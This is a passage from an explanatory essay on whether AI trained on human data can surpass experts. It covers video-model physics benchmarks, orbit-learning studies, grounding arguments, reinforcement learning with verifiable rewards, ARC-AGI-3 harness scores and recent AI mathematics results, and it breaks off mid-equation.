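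These results give some support to training on all public data. Public video covers far more situations than a simulator with a few shapes, so many more new cases would lie between known ones. Such a model would help engineers predict the strength of an alloy whose composition lies between two tested ones. It would be much less reliable at temperatures or pressures that nobody has recorded, and scientists often work in those conditions.

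*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still concludes that video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether passive video can be enough to teach a model how the world works.

### Scores on real experiments

Simulated shapes look nothing like the video that commercial models train on, so Motamed and colleagues filmed real events for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They recorded 66 scenarios twice each from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. In one scenario, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame and generates the next five seconds. The score combines a comparison of pixels with measures of where, when and how much things move. A score of 100% means that the generated video differs from a real recording only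 as much as two real recordings of the same event differ from each other.

The best of the eight models tested, VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. It produced a plausible video of paint smearing on glass but failed on a ball falling into a crate. In Runway Gen 3's video of a burning match touching water, a lit candle appeared. Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating the video, much as Kang's models replaced unusual cases with common ones.

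OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic videos. Shown a real video and one of Sora's, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out the fake only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0%, partly because it often cut to another camera angle. The scoring penalises these cuts heavily, so it underestimates the physical accuracy of Sora's videos.

Scores have risen considerably since then. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) raised the score of an open model, Wan2.2-14B, by guiding it with a sequence of physical events. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) did better by using a second model, V-JEPA 2, to guide the generator towards plausible videos and choose among its attempts.

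| System | Input | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, the best model in the 2025 study | Video | 29.5% |
| Wan2.2-14B | One image | 38.3% |
| Wan2.2-14B guided by a sequence of events | One image | 44.9% |
| MAGI-1, the previous best with video input | Video | About 55% |
| Best system guided by V-JEPA 2 | Video | 62.0% |

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected faults in the benchmark, revising 57.6% of its samples and more than a third of its prompts. It compared six models on both versions, and roughly one pair in four changed order. A lead of a few points on the original test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, though faulty samples are less likely to explain a doubled score. On the revised test, *K2V* (2026) reports 55.0% for its own system and 51.1% for the best competitor that generates one video per scene. It also cites Rädsch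 and colleagues' finding that visual quality and physical understanding remain largely unrelated in current generators.

These results supersede the low scores of 2025, but they don't show that video generators have learned physical laws. Much of the recent gain comes from outside the generator. In *K2V*, for example, a planner decides the state of the scene at chosen moments, and the video model only fills in the motion between them. Such help at the time of use is allowed under the broad claim but not the narrow one. MAGI-1's score of about 55% without V-JEPA 2's guidance is better evidence that the generators themselves have improved.

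### Orbits without gravity

A video score also can't show how a model arrives at its predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, investigated this with planets, because the history of astronomy separates prediction from explanation. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them well. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two masses,

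F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law:

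1. Fine-tune the model on a small sample of the true forces acting on planets.
2. Have it predict the forces in other cases.
3. Use a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fits those predictions.

A model that already represented masses, distances and speeds should need only a few examples to predict the forces well. This model predicted them poorly, and the program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and speeds, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

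The test was partly unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer had little chance of inferring the mass from positions. This doesn't explain the whole result, because three of the five formulas didn't include distance at all.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation in the board game Othello. Models they trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had kept the information it needed to predict the next move and lost other details of the board.

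*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to how Vafa's team presented the data. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network began with no information about which tokens were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was poor. Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training, which made it more accurate. They then varied how many past positions it could use and looked inside it for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

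| Past positions available | Fit to Newton's forces (R²) | Fit to Kepler's ellipses (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

A model given a hundred of a planet's past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. If it is given only two, it has to work out how the planet's motion will change in the next step, as in the rule for the falling ball, and that change is proportional to the force on the planet.

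A transformer can therefore learn a representation of force, and Vafa's result does not rule this out. But Liu and colleagues also found that the model with the longer history predicted more accurately over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who wanted only the lowest prediction error would have chosen Kepler's solution. To get Newton's, Liu and colleagues had to restrict the model in a way that suits Newtonian mechanics, and they had to know which quantities to look for. They did not test whether the model could use its representation of force on a new task, as Vafa and colleagues had done with theirs.

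These models were trained only on orbits, whereas a foundation model is also trained on thousands of textbooks that state Newton's law, and it can apply the law or write a program that does. The result is more worrying for the forecast when a model would have to find laws that nobody has yet written down.

### Whether symbols can have meaning

Some critics argue that no amount of prediction would produce understanding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols. This classic argument for the grounding hypothesis assumes that the system has no connection to anything except symbols.

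Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When an islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

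Today's language models can give sensible advice about bears because they have read far more about bears and sticks than the octopus overheard. Bender and Koller could reply that this is still imitation. A better answer for the forecast is that both arguments concern systems trained on symbols alone, whereas a model trained on pictures and sounds of bears has a connection to something other than symbols. The grounding objection is therefore partly an argument for multimodal training, unless grounding also requires a body that can act.

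### Predicting representations instead of pixels

The computer scientist Yann LeCun accepts that machines can learn from video but objects to predicting every detail of it. According to *A Survey* (2025), a review of how robots learn from simulators and world models, he argues that people build their internal models of the world through visual experience. He opposes predicting pixels because most visual detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is unpredictable. A model that has to reproduce such details wastes limited capacity on them, so he thinks it should predict a more abstract description that can leave them out. Predicting words avoids this problem, but LeCun thinks text contains too little of what people learn by seeing.

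His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The developer hides part of a video and minimises

loss = ‖P(E(visible part)) − E′(hidden part)‖

*E* is a network that turns video into vectors, *P* predicts the vectors of the hidden part, and *E*′ is a slowly updated copy of *E*. The copy helps prevent *E* from giving every video the same vector, which would reduce the loss to zero.

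In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. As in Tong's experiment, the model needed only a little data about actions after training on a great deal of ordinary video.

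The method that scored 62.0% on Physics-IQ also uses V-JEPA 2. *GEOPHYS* (2026) explains that the method scores each candidate video by V-JEPA 2's prediction error, since a large error suggests that something physically odd has happened. A model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on video, could therefore recognise mistakes that the generator made. This is good evidence for LeCun's method and for the premise that a model can learn some physics from video without acting.

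LeCun is a senior author of the study by Tong and colleagues, which trains one model to predict words and images. For images, their standard model predicts the output of a vision network trained to capture what a picture shows, rather than pixels. This worked better for both generating images and answering questions than using encodings designed to reproduce the picture. The model therefore follows part of LeCun's advice in how it handles images, though it still learns text by predicting the next word.

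His objection concerns what a model should predict. If he is right, developers should change the training method, but they could still train on the public data the forecast assumes, since V-JEPA 2 also learned from internet video.

### Bodies and physical action

Benjamin Spiegel rejects the whole approach in his essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient in 2025. He argues that a general intelligence must solve physical problems, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, that can't be reduced to manipulating symbols. For example, a person can play Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. He thinks joining separate systems for text, images and actions won't reproduce the understanding people gain through their bodies, so researchers should start from interaction with the world.

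Spiegel's first premise is about what general intelligence means. The forecast is narrower, since a model could excel at mathematics without being able to untie a knot. His second premise supports the forecast in mathematics, which people do with pen and paper. Whether the third holds depends on how models turn out to work, and Tong and colleagues offer a partial reply to it. When they let their mixture-of-experts model divide its own capacity, it used almost the same experts for describing images as for generating them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer they compared. A single model can therefore learn to use the same components for different tasks, though both tasks were visual and neither involved physical action.

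### Which objections matter for science

These objections have little force in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without visual information. Mathematicians do use mental pictures to find proofs, though, so poor visual reasoning could slow a model's search for them.

In theoretical physics and chemistry, a model's failures on unfamiliar cases matter more than its lack of a body. A model can use an equation it has read to calculate how a ball falls from 20 metres, even if its video predictions are wrong, but no such equation exists yet for a new phenomenon. A model might fit the existing measurements perfectly and still miss the mechanism, as Vafa's model did with orbits, and then fail in the conditions that most interest physicists.

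In medicine and biology, where there is often no simple law to find, accurate predictions within the familiar range can be valuable. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes earlier work in which video models outlined organs and other structures in CT scans and predicted later scans in a sequence. A radiologist could use these outlines and predictions whether or not the model represents the anatomy in terms of cause and effect.

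Spiegel's objection applies directly to laboratory skill, and the problem of telling causes from correlations applies to any science that depends on experiments. Public data helps with the problem of causes, because papers report what happened when researchers intervened. A model can learn from clinical trials that a drug lowers blood pressure, since the researchers compared treated patients with untreated ones. For an untested compound, the model has to extrapolate from similar ones. If it has only learned to match the nearest example, its answer may be wrong without any sign of the error.

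## Whether a model trained on human work can surpass it

Pretraining rewards a model for writing what a person would have written, mistakes included. Suppose that 60% of the people who answer a question online get it right and the rest all give the same wrong answer. A model reaches the lowest possible average loss, 0.67 nats, by giving the right answer a probability of 60%. A model that gave it 99% would be more useful, but its average loss would be 1.85 nats. By this argument, a model trained on human work should level off near the ability of the people it imitates rather than surpass them.

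Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this objection. They assumed unlimited data, in which *k* experts each answer an equal share of the questions. The model with the lowest loss then gives each answer *y* to a question *x* the probability

f(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ f_i(y|x)

where f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert *i* would give that answer. Because the model reproduces the average of the experts, its expected score is the average of theirs, and no average exceeds the best of the numbers in it.

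The proof applies to a model that draws its answers at random from these probabilities, on questions like those the experts answered.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, because the author often knows something that the preceding words don't reveal. A chemist who describes a reaction and then reports a yield of 62% has weighed the product. To predict that number reliably from the description alone, a model would need more knowledge of the reaction than the chemist had before running it. Similarly, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the two factors. To predict the factors, a model has to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying.

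Reaching a low loss on text by thousands of authors may therefore require knowledge that none of them has. But training may never get that far, because Gwern's figures suggest that rare and difficult inferences reduce the loss very little. A model can guess a typical reaction yield, for example, with little effect on its loss. Even if a model learned to predict yields better than chemists can, it would normally write as they do. A user would need to draw out the knowledge with a suitable prompt, such as a description of an experiment that nobody has run.

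### Averaging away mistakes

A model can also improve on its sources when its temperature is lowered. This setting controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from them unchanged. At a temperature of τ, it usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the right answer from 60% to 69%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 98%. Close to zero, the model always gives the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the people in its data.

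Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from Lichess, a free chess site. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They didn't give the models the rules or show them a board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

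At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass those players. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning for the model limited to 1000 by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders, and different players blunder in different ways. A low temperature works like a vote among the players, which removes many of the blunders.

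The third model did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player and a 2000 player. Stronger players probably share more of their weaknesses, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the players make.

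Averaging can remove algebra slips from a model's answers, since people slip in different places. But if nearly all chemists hold the same mistaken belief about a reaction, a lower sampling temperature makes the model repeat it more consistently, which is a serious limitation for science. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

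### Combining separate fields

The other theorem concerns experts who know different things. Suppose there are ten fields and ten experts, each of whom is always right in a different field and guesses at random in the rest. On a test with four choices per question and equal numbers of questions from every field, each expert scores 32.5%. A model trained on all their answers gives the right choice a probability of 32.5% on every question and each wrong choice 22.5%, so it scores 100% at a low temperature.

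This supports the forecast, which requires expert performance in every field. But the theorem holds only if the non-experts' errors cancel. If nine of the ten experts shared a misconception about the tenth field, the model would favor the wrong answer nine to one unless it could identify the specialist from the context.

Each question in this example also belongs to a single field. Designing a drug may require combining chemistry, cell biology and statistics in one chain of reasoning that perhaps nobody in the training data has put together. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that test questions resemble training questions.

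### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Post-training can change what the model is trying to achieve. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which researchers abbreviate to RLVR, works in a loop:

1. Take a pretrained model and a set of problems with answers that a program can check.
2. Have the model write several attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
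3. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compare each reward with the average for that problem.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.
6. Repeat with the adjusted model and other problems.

A widely used algorithm called GRPO makes the comparison in step 4 with

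A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is the reward for attempt *i*, *m* is the average reward and *s* is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This training penalises a mistake that most people make as heavily as one that nobody makes, and it doesn't reward the model for sounding human, so the argument about imitation no longer applies directly. However, the program checks only the final answer, so it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. The model also has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. If it makes eight attempts at a problem and each has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail 66% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, all eight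 fail 99% of the time.

### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. A long calculation may not fit into the computation for one token, but the model can write an intermediate result and use it in the next step. It can also check a step, find an error and try another method. Reinforcement learning strengthens these behaviors when they lead to right answers.

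Another way to spend computation is to try many times. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
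| 1% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 23% |

A user can benefit from repeated attempts only if they can tell which one succeeded. Of the 50 attempts at the problem the model solves 5% of the time, about 47 or 48 will be wrong. A good set of tests can quickly pick out a correct computer program, but someone may have to try all 50 proposed ways to synthesise a drug in a laboratory. Taking the most common answer works if the wrong answers are scattered, but it fails if the model makes one particular mistake 30% of the time.

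The formula also applies to one problem at a time. If a model scores 5% on a test because it always solves the same 5% of the problems and never solves the others, fifty attempts will leave its score at 5%.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing up to hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

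The models with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt at each problem, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points, but the original models overtook them when given many. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its counterpart with reinforcement learning.

Both results can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

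Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school problems. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The effect also appeared in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible. They concluded that the original model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

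Later experiments weaken the claim of an upper bound. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had failed 256 times became solvable, on a held-out test as well as on problems like those in training. But more problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell and hid the gain. When training used only problems that the model had at first failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. This is good evidence that the losses come partly from how developers train, but weaker evidence of entirely new abilities, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

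Longer training may also help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that ProRL, a 2025 experiment, found continued gains on some difficult programming tasks and on some tasks unlike those in training, but no further progress on others. The survey concludes that findings often appear to conflict because the original models differed in how well they already suited the tasks.

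*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with one attempt and with 256 attempts in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at the edge of the model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. The new reasoning comes from the teacher, so this result fits Yue's finding about distillation. A developer can use this method to bring a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one, but there is no teacher for a problem that nobody has solved.

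Studies of the networks' internals give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches models new reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but had one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final choice of words but left its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the parameters move in nearly a straight line during training, and infers that RLVR mostly amplifies reasoning the model favoured from the start. That inference is doubtful, since a straight path can still lead to behaviour the model had never shown before.

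*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that reconciles much of this evidence. A solution with many steps succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 1 in 5 billion |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |

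Training on short problems can make each step more reliable without teaching any new kind of step. A long proof that was practically impossible then becomes routine. The original model could already have written that proof, but only in the sense that random typing could. Yue and colleagues exclude successes that would take an astronomical number of attempts.

The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. The forecast depends on whether a model can solve a problem with a realistic amount of computation, and by that standard reinforcement learning has extended what some models can do. But it still seems to depend on what the model has already learned. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, and a theoretical result that reinforcement learning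 often needs a starting model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability. If a model's training hasn't included a necessary idea in any form, rewarding right answers may never lead the model to it.

### What the dispute means for the narrow claim

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, then any ability a model shows afterwards must have come from pretraining. The narrow claim would then have more support than the scores of pretrained models suggest. But the broad claim would be limited, because more reinforcement learning could not take a model past what it had absorbed from public data.

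If reinforcement learning creates abilities, the successes no longer support the narrow claim, but the broad claim gains a way past the human sources.

The narrow claim has a problem in either case, because a pretrained model that solves a research problem once in 200 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, doesn't perform at the level of an expert. To reach that level, someone has to add a checker and repeated attempts, or train the model to succeed more often, and all of these belong to the broad claim.

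### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation can make a model competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at the most important ones. They say developers have used or will soon use most of the human data in mathematics, programming and science that could improve a strong system. New theorems and discoveries are by definition missing from that data.

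In chess, the models in *Transcendence* learned from human games and reached a rating of about 1500, while AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and far surpassed the best existing chess programs. According to Silver and Sutton, it also found new strategies that changed how people play. Part of the gap is because Zhang's team deliberately trained small models on weak players' games. But even a model trained on grandmasters' games would have had no examples of moves that grandmasters had never considered.

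Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continuously from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years if necessary. They would base rewards on measurements such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a material. They object to using human ratings because a rater judges an idea before anyone has tried it, so an agent can't learn to prefer a good idea that the rater undervalues. According to Physics World, Silver repeated the central point in a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, saying that giving a machine existing knowledge leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

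They also argue from history. An agent trained on the human thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond each of these views by making and testing hypotheses, which an agent that only imitates would have no means of doing.

This argument is strong against the narrow claim but weaker against the broad one. Today's public data records both earlier theories and how people overturned them, so a model can learn how scientists test ideas. Silver and Sutton's own example, the mathematics program AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more with a program that checked them. The broad claim allows this kind of reinforcement learning on top of human data.

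The same example shows why the approach is harder to apply outside mathematics. A computer can check a proof quickly, but at one physical experiment a minute, 100 million experiments would take 190 years. Running many laboratories in parallel could shorten that, and simulations could replace some experiments, though a simulation contains only the physics its programmers already know. An agent that needed its own laboratory measurements to reach expert level would also be evidence against the sufficiency premise, like a model fine-tuned on a drug company's unpublished results.

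### Chollet's objection and the ARC-AGI tests

The researcher François Chollet has a different objection, which is that models fail at tasks that are really new. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports his view that most benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning, which makes them comparatively easy for a system trained on vast amounts of text. If he is right, a model could outscore experts on examinations and still be unable to solve problems that recall doesn't help with.

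Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The second grid in each pair is produced from the first by a rule, such as "fill every closed shape", and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require hardly any knowledge. Two people who took the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the tests. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

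For years, language models did badly at these puzzles. According to the foundation's review of its 2025 competition (ARC Prize, 2025), the test detected the arrival of reasoning systems in 2024. The main advance in 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its own answer. The best entry in that year's competition, which strictly limited computation, scored about 24% on ARC-AGI-2. By the spring of 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both versions as effectively saturated, largely because of software built around the models.

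ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with simple games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what actions do by trying them, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. Players score lower if they need more actions than people do, so trying everything at random earns little. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%.

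Results since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation's Standard harness treats every developer's model alike and passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model has to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

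The foundation now reports a second figure, from what it calls the Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. These are the results on the Standard harness:

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models had used different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large rise for two models released within months of each other.

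The Standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, but the Provider Adapter seems more reasonable for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which preserves and condenses the model's own reasoning and gives the model no information about the games.

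The foundation also varied how much reasoning Astra did:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra needed a lot of inference-time computation to do well without a good memory, although it oddly scored worse at the low setting than with no such computation. Once it had a good memory, the extra computation made almost no difference. Other software can apparently have a similar effect. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

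These results are strong evidence against the claim that models can't handle unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact rules for each game, in a notation it invented as it played, and used them to plan its moves. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Before the scores rose, Chollet had said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor.

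The 99.9% result is weaker evidence of exceeding human work than it appears. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill, and doing better than the median player is much easier than doing better than a scientist. Developers can also train on the 25 public games and others like them, which would make the hidden games less novel. Every reasoning setting, including "none", used a post-trained version of Astra, so its scores are evidence about the broad claim only.

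ARC Prize itself says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a goal that the player can discover. A biologist, by contrast, has to repeat an experiment because the results vary, and may learn only after months of work that the question had no useful answer.

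## What AI systems have achieved in mathematics

AI systems now solve most mathematics problems with known answers, and in 2026 they also began to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. Olympiad and research problems are more informative than exam questions, which no longer separate strong models. Even an open model such as Qwen 3.5 can solve most of the 2025 AIME.

### Problems with known answers

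The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems that require full proofs, each worth seven points. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level after people translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked from the problems in ordinary language, and each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers, so its gold was a company claim, but the claim is easy to check because OpenAI published the proofs.

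The problems were new, so the models can't have memorised the solutions. But the problems require only school mathematics, and their solutions fit on a few pages.

FrontierMath, a collection that Epoch AI commissions from mathematicians, is much harder. Its top level, Tier 4, contains problems that could occupy a specialist for weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

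The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems. A wrong answer key marks right answers as wrong, so the early models may have been better than their scores suggested. But this can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best early model had solved all of them, its true score would have been about 47%.

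FrontierMath problems ask for a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check against a stored one. A model can sometimes get the answer from a pattern it can't prove, which isn't enough in research.

### From false alarms to open problems

According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 found published solutions to some of the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, had missed those solutions. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, and Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he knows of no solution.

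Models were producing new results within months. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed.

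An early version of Astra produced the ten advances that OpenAI announced in August. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison took this to mean $2,000 for each problem. Whether the figure is per problem or for all ten, the cost is small next to a mathematician's salary, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

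A fixed list of problems avoids this difficulty. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems. AI models solved 2 of them (3%) in a run with a fixed budget, and Epoch AI reports 5 (7%) solved across all attempts. Both rates are far below Astra's score on Tier 4. A laboratory that tries thousands of open problems can still solve hundreds at such rates, but the models will usually fail on the one problem a particular mathematician wants solved.

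### The Navier–Stokes result

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the equations for a moving fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇ · u = 0

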